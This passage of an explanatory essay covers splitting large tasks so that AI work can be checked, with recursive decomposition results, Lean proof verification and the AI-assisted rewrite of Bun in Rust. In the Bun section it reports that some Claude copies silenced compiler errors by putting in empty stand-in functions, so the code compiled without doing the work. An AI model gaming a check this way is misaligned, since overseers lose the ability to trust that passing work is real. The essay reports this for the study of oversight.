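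The researchers tested RDD with Llama 3 70B on two simple tasks. One was to pick out a particular letter from each word in a list, which can be done separately for each part of the list. The other was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the resulting list, so the second step needs the result of the first. For comparison, the model worked through the whole list several times and chose its most consistent answer. RDD did better only on longer lists, overtaking the undivided method somewhere between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between five and seven on the reversal task.

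The next table breaks down RDD's results on the letter task when the prompt contained only general examples.

| Words in the list | Divisions correct | Smallest pieces correct | Merges correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

With 90-word lists, the model always divided the list correctly and got 90% of the smallest pieces right, but only 11% of its final answers were right. An error in any piece or merge usually makes the final answer wrong. Suppose the model cuts a 50-word list into five pieces and joins them in four merges. At the rates in the table, the chance that every piece and merge is right is 0.92⁵ × 0.93⁴, or about 49%, close to the 42% observed. Adding examples of the same task to the prompt raised the score on 90-word lists from 11% to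 45%.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two conditions that a split must meet to beat a direct attempt. Each part must be easier than the whole, and the chance of dividing and merging correctly must be higher than the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Meeting both doesn't guarantee that splitting helps. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 60% of the time, always divides it correctly into four parts, and merges the answers correctly 96% of the time. If errors are independent, splitting helps only if the model gets each part right more than about 89% of the time, since 0.96 × 0.89⁴ is about 0.60. A model that solves the whole problem more often has less to gain from splitting.

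The merging step can also repair mistakes in the answers it receives, because the model is given the original problem again. In one failure, the model wrote a dependency in the wrong format, so a copy was told to reverse a list but didn't receive the list. During the merge, the model detected that the list was missing and solved the original problem directly. This check on the whole task is useful, but it works only if the original problem is small enough to solve in one go, which an overseer of very large work can't count on.

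As with ACONIC, the researchers scored the final answers against known solutions. Nobody had to decide whether to accept a part without knowing the right answer, so the results don't show whether dependency labels help a checker find errors. The labels do show which answers were used in which questions, which gives a checker a place to start when the final answer looks wrong.

### How large should a part be?

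Small parts are easier to judge, but dividing a task into them creates more places where two parts might conflict. Each part also needs some background, such as definitions and results from other parts. In a 1,200-line report, for example, the checker of each part might need 20 lines of background unless she reads the whole report.

| Lines per part | Number of parts | Lines to read in total | Pairs of parts that might conflict |
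|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 100 | 12 | 1,440 | 66 |
| 10 | 120 | 3,600 | 7,140 |

Most of the 7,140 pairs of parts are unrelated, but somebody has to decide which ones aren't. Keeping the task as a single part leaves the same possible conflicts inside 1,200 lines of text, where a tired reader may miss them.

Contract-first decomposition suggests dividing a task only until each part can be reliably checked. Further division adds joins between parts without making the work easier to verify. Tomašev and colleagues add that some tasks are too small to hand over, because agreeing on the terms and verifying the result would take more effort than the task is worth. They also warn that overseers who get too many requests to approve small steps may start approving them out of habit. They propose letting routine steps through and asking for a person's attention when a step is critical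 or uncertain.

Where a task is divided matters as much as the size of the parts. There should be few dependencies between parts, so the barrier's height and price belong in the same part. The information passed between parts should also be short and exact, like the disk positions in the Towers of Hanoi, rather than pages of notes, as in Ought's programming relay.

### What a proof checker settles

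Formal mathematics comes closest to contract-first decomposition in practice. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The formal statement of a lemma serves as its contract, because anyone can use the lemma without reading its proof. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still check that the lemmas together imply the theorem. The author can therefore test how the parts fit together before proving any of them. If one of the lemmas is false, nobody will be able to prove it, and the author will have to find another division.

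In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs with no remaining "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs, and they take responsibility for their correctness.

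Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A Lean proof removes much of that work because a computer checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. The proofs are public, so outsiders can repeat the check.

The computer can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to know whether *a* − *b* can be negative, and writes the question in Lean using the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's subtraction for these numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is true under this definition but false in ordinary arithmetic. A person who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition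 it uses, with the original problem.

She should also look at the list of assumptions, since an author can add an axiom without writing "sorry". If she plans to rely on the English manuscript, she has to check that it states the same theorem as the Lean version. These checks are usually far less work than checking the proof, but a mistake in them is serious because the computer may have verified a proof of a different theorem.

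### Which checks ran on parts of Bun, and which on the whole

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, while Rust's compiler rejects code with many of the mistakes they make in doing so. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model worked at once and produced about a million lines of code in 11 days. He is describing his own project, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

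Sumner divided the translation by file. Each of the 1,448 Zig files served as a contract for its Rust version, which was supposed to behave the same way. Some dependencies, such as how long each piece of memory stays in use, ran across many files. Before the translation began, Claude traced these through the whole program and recorded them in a shared guide. Sumner then tried the procedure on three files before starting on the rest.

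| Check | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Review by two copies of Claude that hadn't written the code | One file, and later one package or one fix |
| Rust's compiler | One of about 100 packages |
| Starting Bun and running its commands | The whole program |
| The existing test suite, with over a million individual checks | The whole program, one behaviour at a time |

Two reviewers had approved every file before any of the code ran. They caught some errors that the compiler couldn't, including one where the new code passed memory to another library and then released it while the library was still using it.

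The compiler checks came next, and they required dividing the program differently. Because the old program was a single unit, its parts could depend on one another in circles. Rust packages can't do this, so Claude had to work out where the entangled code belonged and move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some copies of Claude made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, which met the contract "this package compiles" without doing the work, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

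The tests could run only once the whole program worked, but each one checked something small, such as how Bun handles a particular kind of file, and a failure usually came with a record of where the program had stopped. So the work was divided differently for writing and for checking. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they ran on the new program as they had on the old one. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

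The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs code placed inside a certain kind of safety check, while Rust removes the equivalent check, and the code inside it, from the version that users get. This broke a feature for users but not for developers.

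Another fault was a missed dependency between stages. One copy of Claude put in a temporary number and noted that a later stage would supply the real one, but no later stage did. The temporary number cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The code still compiled and passed the tests. If replacing the number had been a separate subtask, somebody would have been responsible for checking that it was done.

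Translating a program is an unusually favourable case, because the old program supplied both the contract for each file and the tests for the whole. Someone overseeing a new program would have to write both, and any requirement she forgot could be missing from both.
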